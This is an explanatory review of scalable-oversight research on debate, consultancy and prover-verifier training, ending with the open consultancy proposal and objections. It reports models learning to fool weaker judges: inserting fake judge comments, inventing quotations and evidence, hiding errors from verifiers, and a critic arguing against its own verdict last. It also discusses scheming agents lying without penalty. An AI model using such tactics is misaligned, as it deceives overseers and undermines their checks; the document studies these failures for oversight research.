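Kenton and colleagues used best-of-4 for the debaters in their main experiment, then repeated the debates with a single sample and found that judge accuracy did not drop substantially. Best-of-4 did raise the debater's Elo rating, so it made the arguments more persuasive without making the judge much more accurate. The researchers call this a "mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method, since best-of-N is meant to imitate training.

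They also found a weaker link between persuasiveness and truth across models. All five debaters did better when defending the right answer. On tasks where only the agents could read the source text, this advantage was slightly larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. There was no clear trend on tasks where the judge had the same material as the agents.

The two studies scored arguments differently. Kenton and colleagues showed all four arguments to Gemini Pro 1.5, the model that had written them, and asked it to pick the most persuasive. They had no access to its log probabilities, and they thought comparing real arguments with each other was sounder than comparing them with a stock reply. They also expected Gemini Pro 1.5 to judge arguments better than the weaker models would. But the argument a strong model picks isn't necessarily the one most likely to persuade a weak judge.

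Khan and colleagues found some evidence that this matters. When they replaced the scoring model with GPT-4-Base, a version without chat training, and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with the debaters' persuasiveness. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in Kenton and colleagues' Elo comparison, Gemini Pro 1.5 was both the scoring model and the judge, and best-of-4 still didn't significantly improve accuracy.

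The smaller N is another possible explanation. Four samples allow a divergence of at most 0.64 nats per argument, about a third of what 16 allow. Yet four can be enough to change who wins. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-4 won 62% of its debates against the same model without selection. Their strongest model, GPT-4-Turbo, gained little from larger N. With best-of-16, it won only 50.4% of debates against itself with best-of-8. Best-of-32 brought no further gain, but they had also raised the randomness for that setting, which may have hurt the arguments.

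Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. On most tasks in the later study, agents had no hidden text to quote from, so selection couldn't favour arguments with more verified evidence, and judges could use their own knowledge. But Kenton and colleagues didn't report a benefit from best-of-4 on the hidden-text tasks either. With 128 questions per task, they could easily have missed an improvement of two or three percentage points.

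Differences between models seem to have raised accuracy more than selection did in the earlier study. The 20 debaters ranged from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4-Turbo, so a line fitted to all of them largely compares weak models with strong ones. The accuracy of human judges also suggests this. It was stable across the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, with or without selection, but lower when the debaters were Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. These experiments used different questions, so they can't rule out a modest effect of selection.

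Those two weaker models did about equally well with human judges, even though their Elo ratings from model judges were 139 points apart. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models find different things persuasive. The liars' arguments in their main human experiment were selected for what convinces GPT-4-Turbo, so the human judges' accuracy in debate doesn't show how people would do against arguments selected for what convinces people.

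### Much stronger selection in a picture game

An informal experiment from 2026 applied far more pressure than best-of-32 by using images, as the 2018 debate proposal did. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and showed only four of them to the judge, a small image classifier. A consultant that could see the whole image claimed that it belonged to one of ten classes and chose all four cells. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four cells to make the judge doubt the claim.

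The agent claimed whichever class would score best with the judge, rather than being assigned a wrong answer to defend. It therefore lied whenever a lie scored better than the truth.

There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells from 36, few enough for a program to evaluate them all. The researchers could therefore set the strength of selection with a *quantilizer*, a rule that ranks the options and picks at random from the top portion. If it picks from the top sixteenth, no option becomes more than 16 times as likely as under random choice, the same ceiling as in best-of-16. The settings range from picking cells at random to always taking the best option. A consultant that always shows the single best view diverges from random choice by about 11 nats, compared with at most 1.84 nats for an argument chosen by best-of-16.

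The table gives the share of images for which the agent's claim was true. In the "whitened" versions, the researchers removed the simple statistical differences between classes, which makes it harder for a simple classifier to tell the classes apart.

| Images | Random cells | Consultancy, strongest selection | Debate, strongest selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
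| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Stronger selection made the consultant's claims less truthful on all six sets of images, by up to 22.8 percentage points. In debate, where the model faced an opponent, truthfulness stayed close to its starting level. This matches the contrast Khan and colleagues found between consultancy and debate, in a setting where no model was trained to be honest.

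Debate hardly improved on random cells, though. With equally strong players, it was at most 2.9 points ahead. An agent with random cells claims the class that the judge finds most likely on average over all possible views, and this average is already quite reliable. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping the agent away from rare views that fool the classifier.

In consultancy, the judge's own accuracy rose at first on five of the six sets, as the consultant found more informative cells, then fell once selection was strong enough to exploit the classifier's mistakes. If the experiment had stopped at a smaller N, selection would have appeared to help the judge. Results for N up to 32 are therefore a poor guide to the effects of much stronger optimisation.

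The researchers also trained judges on the evidence that the agents actually chose, using a more limited search. Judges who could see the agent's claim then reached 94.4% accuracy on MNIST with consultancy, and no form of debate did meaningfully better. The model judges in the story experiments had no such training, which may explain some of debate's advantage over consultancy under selection. Consultancy may also look better on pictures because a few random cells often reveal what an image shows, while a few random sentences from a story would rarely answer a question about it.

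## Training agents to persuade

Unlike best-of-N, training can make a rare way of arguing common. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, describes a Gemini model that was trained to solve mathematics problems and rewarded when a weaker model accepted its solution. The model learned to add fake comments from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. If one solution in 10,000 had contained them at the start, best-of-16 could not have raised the share above 0.16%.

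### Reinforcement learning with Claude 2

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt to train debaters on QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. One version of Claude 2 wrote an argument for each of the two answers, without seeing the opposing argument, and another version judged them. Each argument's reward was the judge's logit for its answer minus the logit for the other answer. A logit is the raw score from which a model calculates the probability of its next word. If the judge gave one answer a 73% probability, the argument for it earned a reward of about 1 and the opposing argument earned about −1.

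Training made the debater more persuasive, and best-of-N sampling from the trained model increased the effect. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the right answers, which raised the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67% even after training on the same questions, so the first judge probably improved by getting better at evaluating arguments.

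More persuasive debaters didn't make the judge much more accurate. Radhakrishnan attributed this more to the models' limited ability than to debate itself.

### Training on pairs of speeches

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found a clearer effect with a smaller model, Llama-3-8B. They first fine-tuned it to imitate 2,574 speeches from earlier QuALITY debates. About a fifth came from the human debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment, and the rest were GPT-4-Turbo arguments that Khan and colleagues had selected with best-of-32. The model had therefore seen many skilled defences of wrong answers before it received any reward. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned to give well-calibrated probabilities.

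They then trained the model to win, using a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Ordinary DPO takes two responses to the same prompt, one labelled as better, and makes that one more likely relative to the other.

To get such pairs, Arnesen and colleagues had one debater write two alternative speeches on each of its turns. A two-round debate therefore branched into four transcripts and gave three pairs of speeches. The reward for a speech was the judge's final confidence in the speaker's answer. For an opening speech, the researchers averaged this confidence over the two transcripts that contained it. They did this for both sides of 1,252 questions, which gave 7,512 pairs, and then repeated the process with the improved model.

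Let *x* be the prompt, which includes the answer to defend, and let *y*₀ and *y*₁ be two speeches with rewards *r*₀ and *r*₁. The training target is a probability that *y*₀ is the better speech:

P = σ(γ × (*r*₀ − *r*₁))

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. The constant γ, which was 7 for debate, sets how strongly a difference in the judge's confidence counts. The model's own preference between the speeches is:

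P_θ = σ(β × [ln(π_θ(*y*₀|*x*)/π_ref(*y*₀|*x*)) − ln(π_θ(*y*₁|*x*)/π_ref(*y*₁|*x*))])

Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to a speech, and π_ref is the probability before this stage of training. P_θ rises above one half when training has made *y*₀ more likely relative to *y*₁. The constant β, set at 0.5, keeps the model close to its starting point, because a larger β means that a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to reach the target. The whole loss is:

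loss = H(P, P_θ) + α × (imitation loss on the better speech)

H is the cross-entropy, −P × ln P_θ − (1 − P) × ln(1 − P_θ), which is smallest when P_θ equals P. The imitation loss falls as the better speech becomes more likely. Without this loss, the model could reach the target by making both speeches less likely, as long as the probability of the worse one fell faster. The imitation loss had a weight α of only 0.005. In the paper's printed formula, this term is plus α times the probability of the better speech. Minimizing that would push the probability down, but according to the text, the term is meant to raise it.

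Suppose the judge ends up 70% confident after one speech and 50% after the other. P is then σ(1.4), or about 80%. To match it, the model has to increase the likelihood of the better speech relative to the worse one by a factor of about 16. If the judge's confidence differs by only one percentage point, the factor is 1.15. Ordinary DPO would set a target of 100% in both cases, however much better one speech was. In tests after one round of training, a model trained with the modified loss beat one trained with ordinary DPO.

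### The training never compares the two answers

Both speeches in a pair defend the same assigned answer, so the loss never compares a speech for the right answer with a speech for the wrong one. If the judge finds the right answer easier to believe, every speech for it may earn 20 points more than any speech for the wrong one. But adding the same amount to *r*₀ and *r*₁ leaves P unchanged, so this advantage has no effect on training.

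Training teaches the model to argue better for whichever answer it is assigned, but gives it no incentive to prefer the right one. Even if the judge accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones, the model would not learn that honesty is more likely to succeed. The same is true of Radhakrishnan's debater, because its prompt also fixed the answer. Both experiments test how well a judge copes with trained persuaders. Testing whether a protocol makes agents honest requires an agent that also chooses its answer.

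### Debaters and consultants after training

Arnesen and colleagues tested the models on 433 new questions. The imitation model won 31% of its debates against the other versions saved during training, and the fully trained model won 67%. When each model debated a copy of itself, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained model (p < 10⁻⁶). One copy always defends the right answer, so training must have helped the side defending it a little more than the side defending the wrong answer. The researchers hadn't used the right answers to train the debaters, and they hadn't trained the judge on these debaters' speeches.

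The researchers trained a consultant the same way but without an opponent. The judge sided with the imitation model 36% of the time and with the fully trained consultant 50% of the time. Judge accuracy showed no trend and averaged 68%.

Judge accuracy can stay flat during training even if lies succeed more often. With right and wrong answers assigned equally often, the win rate and judge accuracy together determine how often the judge accepts each kind. If accuracy was 68% both before and after training, the judge went from accepting about 54% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones to accepting 68% and 32%. This calculation is rough because 68% is an average over training, but it suggests that lies became nearly twice as successful, and that accuracy didn't fall only because the judge also accepted more right answers.

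### How much of debate's lead comes from hearing both sides

Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger baselines, *ensembled consultancy* and *double consultancy*, to find out how much debate gains from letting the judge read both sides. They used the same trained consultant in all three versions of consultancy and changed only what the judge read.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
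|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer in separate sessions, with the judge's confidence averaged afterwards | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together, by consultants who can't see each other's | 75% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers together, by debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

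The accuracies are averages over all the versions saved during training.

Ensembled consultancy helps a judge who agrees too readily. Suppose a judge is 90% confident in the right answer after hearing the case for it, and 70% confident in the wrong answer after hearing the case for that one. In single consultancy, this judge accepts whichever answer is argued for and is right half the time. Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's confidence in the right answer across the two sessions, which gives (90% + 30%)/2, or 60%, so the judge gets the question right. In general, the judge only has to find the case for the right answer more convincing than the case for the wrong one.

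Double consultancy closes seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate. Most of debate's lead in this experiment therefore came from the judge hearing both sides, which supports the objection that consultancy is too weak a baseline. A developer could get much of debate's benefit by asking a model to argue for each answer separately and showing the judge both arguments.

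The last two points reflect both the debaters' chance to reply and their training against an opponent. Replies probably contributed little, because judges were just as accurate with separately trained debaters who made only one speech each. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that training against an opponent discouraged tricks that exploit the judge.

When the imitation model could choose which answer to defend, it picked the right one on 66% of the questions. On these questions, debate scored 82.5% and double consultancy 82.2%. On the rest, debate scored 65.7% and double consultancy 62.0%, so most of debate's small lead came from questions the model would have got wrong. On those questions, the supposed liar may have believed the wrong answer it defended, and its opponent may not have believed the right one. This split is only approximate, because the model had not been trained to answer questions.

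### What the models learned to do

The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the imitation model's. The trained consultant quoted 70% less, although this difference was barely statistically significant. Of the quoted material in the consultant's closing speeches, 98% had already appeared in its opening ones.

Arnesen and colleagues then evaluated the same models with GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge. Win rates under GPT-4o and the original judge were almost perfectly correlated for debaters (0.98) but much less so for consultants (0.51), so part of what the consultants had learned worked mainly on the judge used in training.

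Debaters may have learned to quote more because unsupported claims look weak next to an opponent's genuine quotations. But these results come from an 8-billion-parameter model arguing about stories, and they can't rule out that a stronger model might find deceptive arguments that remain convincing after an opponent replies.

### Rewarding a model for convincing mistakes

Arnesen and colleagues trained each model to defend both right and wrong answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI rewarded a model specifically for wrong answers that passed as correct. They had a *prover* write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and a smaller *verifier* score how likely each solution was to be correct. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main example the verifier was trained with a thousandth as much computation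 as the prover.

The prompt told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier of a correct solution in the helpful role, or an incorrect one in the sneaky role. The experimenters needed the correct answers to calculate this reward, so the method can train a dishonest model for a test but can't supervise a model on problems whose answers nobody can check.

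The sneaky prover had more freedom than a dishonest debater in a QuALITY debate because the experimenters required it to give a wrong answer but didn't specify which one. It could therefore look for the mistake that the verifier was most likely to miss.

For each problem, the prover wrote a batch of solutions. Let *V*′ be the verifier's score for one solution minus the batch average. The sneaky prover's reward was then:

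- *V*′ for an incorrect solution with an above-average score
- −*V*′ for a correct solution with an above-average score
- −1 for any other solution

An unconvincing solution therefore earned a penalty whether it was right or wrong. Kirchner and colleagues also tried giving every incorrect solution the verifier's full score and every correct one a fixed penalty. The sneaky prover then quickly learned to give wrong solutions but took longer to make them convincing. The researchers suspect that its solutions also developed a recognisable style, which let the verifier reject them without checking the mathematics. A judge can do well against such a liar without finding the error, just as it can against one that concedes.

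After each round, a new verifier was trained on solutions from all the earlier provers, and a new prover was then trained against it. With each round, the provers took longer to learn to fool the verifier. The early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones could be correct except for a single error, such as turning a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation.

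People working under a time limit also became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions over successive rounds. This suggests that a model trained to fool a small model can also learn to fool people. The evidence is weak, however, because it comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed.

In another test, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for a high score. They counted an attack on the verifier as successful if fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were still correct. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fourth round of training. Verifiers ten times larger than those resisted the attack from the first round, at least for the 8,000 training steps the researchers allowed. So a model can learn to write mostly wrong solutions without being told to, because a weak verifier gives them high scores.

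### Ordinary training without an assigned lie

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models given ordinary training have the same effect on people. They used Llama-2-7B for QuALITY questions and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for programming problems. The question-answering model picked one of two answers and argued for it, and nobody told it to defend a wrong one.

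The researchers trained the model with two reward models, which predict how people would rate a response. One had learned from human judgements of arguments about QuALITY, collected by Khan and colleagues, and the other from the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because human evaluators had tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

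People then judged the outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes per question, with access to the passage, or ten minutes per program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of QuALITY arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
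| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were correct hardly more often than before. Wen and colleagues counted accepted errors only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that they were comparing the same problems. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

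After training, the question-answering model invented more believable evidence and no longer argued for one answer at the start and the other at the end. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. One of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt.

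These results don't show that the models knew they were wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model makes many sincere errors on hard questions, and it may only have learned to write more convincingly about whatever answer it picked, without intending to deceive the judge.

This may help explain why a method for detecting deliberate sabotage failed here. The method uses a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, researchers trained a model to write flawed programs in response to a trigger, and a probe identified those programs with a score of 99.3%, where chance is 50%. Wen and colleagues adapted the method to their own programming model, where it did little better than chance. If the model didn't represent its errors as errors, the probe had no such signal to detect. Whatever the reason, the method's success on a model trained to sabotage didn't carry over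 to misleading answers that arose from ordinary training.

### Training with a critic in 2026

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested whether an opponent can prevent this kind of damage. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. One copy of the model, Alice, solved a problem and chose her own answer. Another copy, Bob, criticised the solution. Alice's reward was her share of the judge's eight votes, and Bob's was the remaining share.

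Bob had no assigned answer, but he always gained when the judge rejected Alice's. On problems that Alice solved correctly, the reward pushed him to argue for a false verdict. Under a prompt that told him to confirm correct solutions, he often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and he ended up behaving the same way as under a prompt that told him to attack.

The judge's verdicts stayed reliable when Bob served as critic. Without him, they became less reliable, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with Bob, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward. The roughly two-point gain from debate is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak with debate and declined without it. That stability is more useful than the gain, because a developer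 who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

When Bob could write as much as he liked, his long critiques swayed the judge almost every time, so the researchers limited him to between 50 and 150 words. They also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob then learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution and to claim falsely that she had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the judge's weakness, whereas extra rounds had made little difference in earlier experiments with prompted debaters and debaters trained on stories.

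In an informal experiment from the same year, researchers trained Qwen3-30B on mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and then argue against it in its last, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, even though the solver's accuracy kept rising. The published curves come from a single training run. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that the Qwen model could solve most of these problems before training. The model's critiques could also run to several hundred words, well above DeepMind's limit.

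The DeepMind researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, sometimes giving herself away by mentioning the instruction in her solution. As training continued, she began to ignore it and reached about the same peak accuracy as without it, probably because correct solutions were an easier way to win. When the weakened judge worked without a critic, she first learned to ignore the instruction and then began to exploit the judge. The researchers gave Bob a similar instruction, to mislead the weakened judge, and training didn't stop him from inventing errors in Alice's solutions.

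An agent instructed to lie may therefore learn to tell the truth if that earns it more reward. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding the sneaky prover only for wrong answers. Arnesen and colleagues avoided it by comparing only speeches that argued for the same answer.

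## Letting the agent choose: the case for open consultancy and the objections

When the experimenter assigns the answer, training can only teach the agent to defend that answer better. In *Open consultancy*, published in March 2024, Fabien Roger proposed letting the agent choose which answer to defend, even if the agent may be scheming. He argues that if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, training an agent to be as convincing as possible will push it towards the truth.

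### Training the agent, then trusting its choice

Roger considers questions with two possible answers, an agent that knows more than the judge, and a judge who isn't an expert but whom the developers trust. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent picks an answer.
2. The agent writes a justification for it.
3. The judge reads both and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. This estimate is the agent's reward.

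After training, the agent picks an answer to each new question as if it would have to justify it, and the developers take that pick as the final answer without involving the judge. In ordinary consultancy, as Roger describes it, the agent is randomly assigned an answer to argue for, and the judge's verdict is the final answer even after training.

Open consultancy can therefore work even if the judge is often fooled, provided that training on the judge's scores still leads the agent to pick right answers. Its success depends on how often the agent's pick is right, which can differ a lot from judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues later used open consultancy as a baseline, as did Elasky and colleagues, who chose it because it doesn't force the consultant to argue for something false. Neither group trained the agent, and both took the judge's verdict as the outcome, so they didn't test the proposal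 as Roger described it.

Roger points out that the method is close to RLHF, where the model also chooses what to say. But RLHF raters care about more than whether an answer convinces them, and the reward model may have learned the true answers to some questions, which can't happen on questions nobody can answer.

If developers also want to train the judge, they must keep it from learning that the agent usually picks well. Otherwise, it would trust every pick, every answer would earn the maximum reward, and the agent would stop learning. Roger's solution is to train the judge on similar questions with known answers, using a consultant whose answers are assigned at random. The judge should then score each justification in open consultancy as if the agent had not chosen the answer.

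### When the agent picks the right answer

Let *c*_c be how convincing the judge finds the best case the agent can make for the correct answer, and *c*_i the same for the incorrect one. If the agent knows both values and training has taught it to maximise its reward, it picks the correct answer whenever

*c*_c > *c*_i

This holds for a scheming agent too. It may aim to give the wrong answer, but it gets less reward each time it does, and training makes choices that reduce reward rarer.

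The judge in the earlier example is 90% confident after hearing the case for the right answer and 70% confident after hearing the case for the wrong one, and is therefore right only half the time in assigned consultancy. In open consultancy, the agent gets a reward of 0.9 for arguing for the right answer and 0.7 for arguing for the wrong one, so it always picks the right one. The judge doesn't need to know that 70% is a low score for this kind of question, because the agent makes the comparison.

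If *c*_c equals *c*_i, a scheming agent can lie without penalty and may be wrong every time, whereas assigned consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew the judge couldn't tell the right answer from the wrong one on a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI. If *c*_i is higher, even an agent with no wish to deceive will learn to pick the wrong answer.

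Open consultancy therefore turns small differences in how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers into large differences in accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts right answers 60% of the time and wrong ones 50% of the time. Assigned consultancy is then 55% accurate and open consultancy 100%. If the two rates are reversed, the accuracies are 45% and 0%.

Over a set of questions, the accuracy of open consultancy depends on how often the right answer is more convincing, while that of assigned consultancy depends on the average size of its lead. The two can come apart:

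| Right answer ahead | Wrong answer ahead | Assigned consultancy | Open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 80% of questions, by 10 points | On 20% of questions, by 50 points | 49% | 80% |
| On 40% of questions, by 80 points | On 60% of questions, by 10 points | 63% | 40% |

Most published results are averages. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, human judges accepted a consultant's right answers 56 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. This is encouraging for open consultancy, but we can't tell from an average on how many questions the wrong answer was more convincing.

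### Judges whose reactions the agent can't predict

Roger also argues that open consultancy can beat debate. In his first toy model, the judge's reaction to each answer is a score drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The mean is +*e* for the correct answer and −*e* for the incorrect one, and *s* is much larger than *e*. The truth is therefore slightly easier to defend on average, but any single reaction is mostly chance.

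A debate judge picks the answer with the higher score. The difference between the scores has mean 2*e* and standard deviation *s*√2, so the probability that debate gives the right answer is

Φ(2*e* / (*s*√2)) = Φ(√2 × *e*/*s*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With *e* = 0.1*s*, this is Φ(0.14), or about 56%.

The agent in open consultancy has to choose an answer before it knows how the judge will react. Its expected score is +*e* for the truth and −*e* for the lie, so the truth is always the better choice in expectation. In assigned consultancy, a judge who accepts any answer with a score above zero is right with probability Φ(*e*/*s*).

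| *e*/*s* | Assigned consultancy | Debate | Open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 76% | 100% |
| 1 | 84% | 92% | 100% |

Training averages out the noise in the judge's verdicts, so the agent's choice reflects what it has learned from many of them, whereas a debate gives one noisy verdict per question. With *e* = 0.1*s*, the judge would have to score about 200 arguments for each side before the difference between the two sides' average scores was twice its standard error. The agent can't collect that many scores on every question, so it has to learn from other questions that true answers tend to score higher.

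Roger calls three of the model's assumptions somewhat unrealistic. The first is that the noise in the two scores is independent. A judge in a generous mood, for example, would raise both scores, and comparing them would remove that error. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.9, debate would be right about 67% of the time instead of 56%.

He also assumes that the agent can't predict the noise, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. An agent that could predict the judge's reactions perfectly would pick whichever answer the judge would score higher, and would be right exactly as often as debate. If the agent can predict a share *p* of the variance, its accuracy is Φ(√2 × *e*/(*s*√*p*)). For *e* = 0.1*s*, its accuracy is 92% when it can predict 1% of the variance and 67% when it can predict 10%. A capable agent trained for a long time against one fixed judge could plausibly learn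 to predict that much, so the advantage over debate may shrink as agents improve.

The third assumption is that a justification is just as convincing when the judge also reads the opposing one, but the main reason for holding a debate is that an opposing argument can make a justification less convincing.

The model also assumes that the truth has the same small advantage on every question. If some kinds of question favoured the lie, the agent could learn to recognise them, and averaging out the noise would make it more consistently wrong on those questions.

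In Roger's second toy model, agents support their answers with quotations, but the judge reads only Spanish, and the agents don't know this. A Spanish quotation supporting the correct answer makes the judge certain, and any other quotation leaves the judge at 50%. If 5% of the texts are in Spanish, debate is right on those and on half of the rest, or 52.5% overall. In open consultancy, the agent doesn't know which texts the judge can read, so it always defends the correct answer in case the judge can read this one.

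This result also depends on the agent not knowing which texts the judge can read. If a scheming agent worked out that the judge reads only Spanish, it could lie about the other 95% of the texts without losing any reward.

### Reasoning before choosing

A third advantage of letting the agent choose doesn't depend on the judge's weaknesses. Some questions, such as whether a complicated mathematical statement is true, need a long calculation with an unpredictable result. An agent with an assigned answer has little reason to do that calculation in front of the judge, because half the time the result would support the other side. It does better to start from its assigned answer and look for an argument for it.

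An agent that may choose its answer can write out its reasoning before committing to one. Roger calls this variant "CoT-before" open consultancy, after chain of thought, the usual name for a model's written reasoning. Judges could encourage the practice by treating an open-ended calculation as a sign of good faith. The benefit depends on whether writing out the reasoning helps the agent. An agent that already knows the answer can write reasoning that only looks open-ended and leads to whichever answer it wants.

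### Khan's objection

Akbir Khan, who led the GPT-4-Turbo debate experiments and had commented on a draft of Roger's proposal, saw no reason to believe its starting assumption that *c*_c exceeds *c*_i when the judge hears only one side. He wrote that he could argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational, and that a non-expert who heard only one of these arguments might accept it. In a debate, the judge sees both arguments and can choose only one.

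Khan argues more broadly that how convincing an argument is depends on the setting. The same text may persuade a judge in consultancy and fail in debate, where an opponent can point out the faulty step. A judge's confidence in the two answers has to add up to 100% in debate, but in consultancy a judge may end up 95% sure of each answer on separate occasions. A comparison that applies consultancy scores to debate therefore leaves out the opponent's contribution.

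Khan expects both open and assigned consultancy to work well when the truth is more convincing than the lie. In the difficult cases, where the lie is more convincing, he prefers assigned consultancy, because a scheming agent free to choose its answer would take every chance to mislead.

He thought the choice of baseline should depend on the problem. In scalable oversight, the judge lacks expertise, so interaction between two experts matters most. In *AI control*, which studies how to use models safely even if they are scheming, the main constraints are the scheming and the limited budget for checking a model's work, so he agreed that open consultancy was the better baseline there.

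Roger accepted much of this. He agreed that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very smart AIs, especially if those AIs gained little from written reasoning. He also conceded that he might have overstated its advantage over assigned consultancy, and the post now says it is "usually" better instead of "always" better. But he thought experiments would have to establish when an opponent becomes necessary, and that developers should be able to identify questions on which the judge's scores are uninformative.

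That seems feasible when the two sides are equally convincing. Without knowing the truth, developers could have the agent argue for each answer in turn and discard the question if the scores were close. This method wouldn't catch the cases that worried Khan most, because the scores follow the same pattern whether the judge is misled towards the wrong answer or correctly persuaded of the right one.

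Roger forecast results on two question sets then in use. He gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY. He based this partly on experiments by Khan and colleagues, in which consultants were more convincing when defending the right answer, even after strong selection. For the variant that reasons before choosing, he gave a 50% probability on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

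In those experiments, selection had narrowed the gap between the win rates for right and wrong answers. Roger expected the gap to grow in *log odds*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which he considers the natural scale for rewarding convincingness. Suppose selection raises a judge's confidence from 80% to 99% in right answers and from 40% to 80% in wrong ones. The gap shrinks from 40 to 19 percentage points but grows from 1.8 to 3.2 in log odds. A larger gap in log odds would strengthen the signal in favour of the truth wherever the truth is already ahead, but it would not change which answer is ahead.

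### Michael's objection and open debate

Julian Michael, who defended the equal split of right and wrong answers for comparing protocols, objected that letting a trained agent choose its answer isn't specific to consultancy, though he didn't dispute the idea itself. In proper debate training, the reward for winning would also lead the model to choose the answer it thought most likely to win, then defend it against the next most likely. Open consultancy should therefore be compared with this *open debate*, rather than with a debate with assigned answers.

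In the noisy toy model, his objection removes open consultancy's entire advantage. With *e* = 0.1*s*, the true answer wins 56% of debates and the false one 44%. An agent that can't predict the noise but has learned these odds picks the truth every time, just as the open consultant does. If Khan is also right that opponents make lies less convincing, open debate keeps that benefit.

Roger replied that he hadn't really considered debate as a reward signal, and agreed that using it that way would bring the benefits of open consultancy. His proposal still sets a sensible standard. Open consultancy is simpler and requires fewer resources, so researchers who advocate debate should show that adding an opponent helps.

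Michael also thought that debaters could reason before choosing an answer, for instance by sampling many chains of thought and seeing which answers they reach. Roger agreed that this would often produce a good case for the correct answer, but doubted it would for the incorrect one. If honest reasoning rarely leads to the wrong answer, the debater defending that answer has to work backwards from it to find a justification, and the judge would then be comparing two different kinds of argument.

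Roger proposed a protocol in which the judge reads the open consultant's reasoning together with the arguments of two ordinary debaters, who may dispute what the consultant wrote. The judge makes the final decision, so a person can follow how it was reached, but the judge's noise again affects the outcome. Roger suspected that for some tasks the consultant's reasoning would be so much better as evidence than anything the debaters wrote that it would be odd to call the protocol a debate.

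He also proposed *distilled debate*, in which developers train an agent to predict who would win a debate and use its prediction as the answer without holding the debate. The prediction averages out the judge's noise and still accounts for certain lies that an opponent would have exposed. However, the user gets an answer with no arguments to inspect, and the agent no longer benefits from reasoning before it commits to an answer. As in open consultancy, an agent that could predict the judge's errors would reproduce them.

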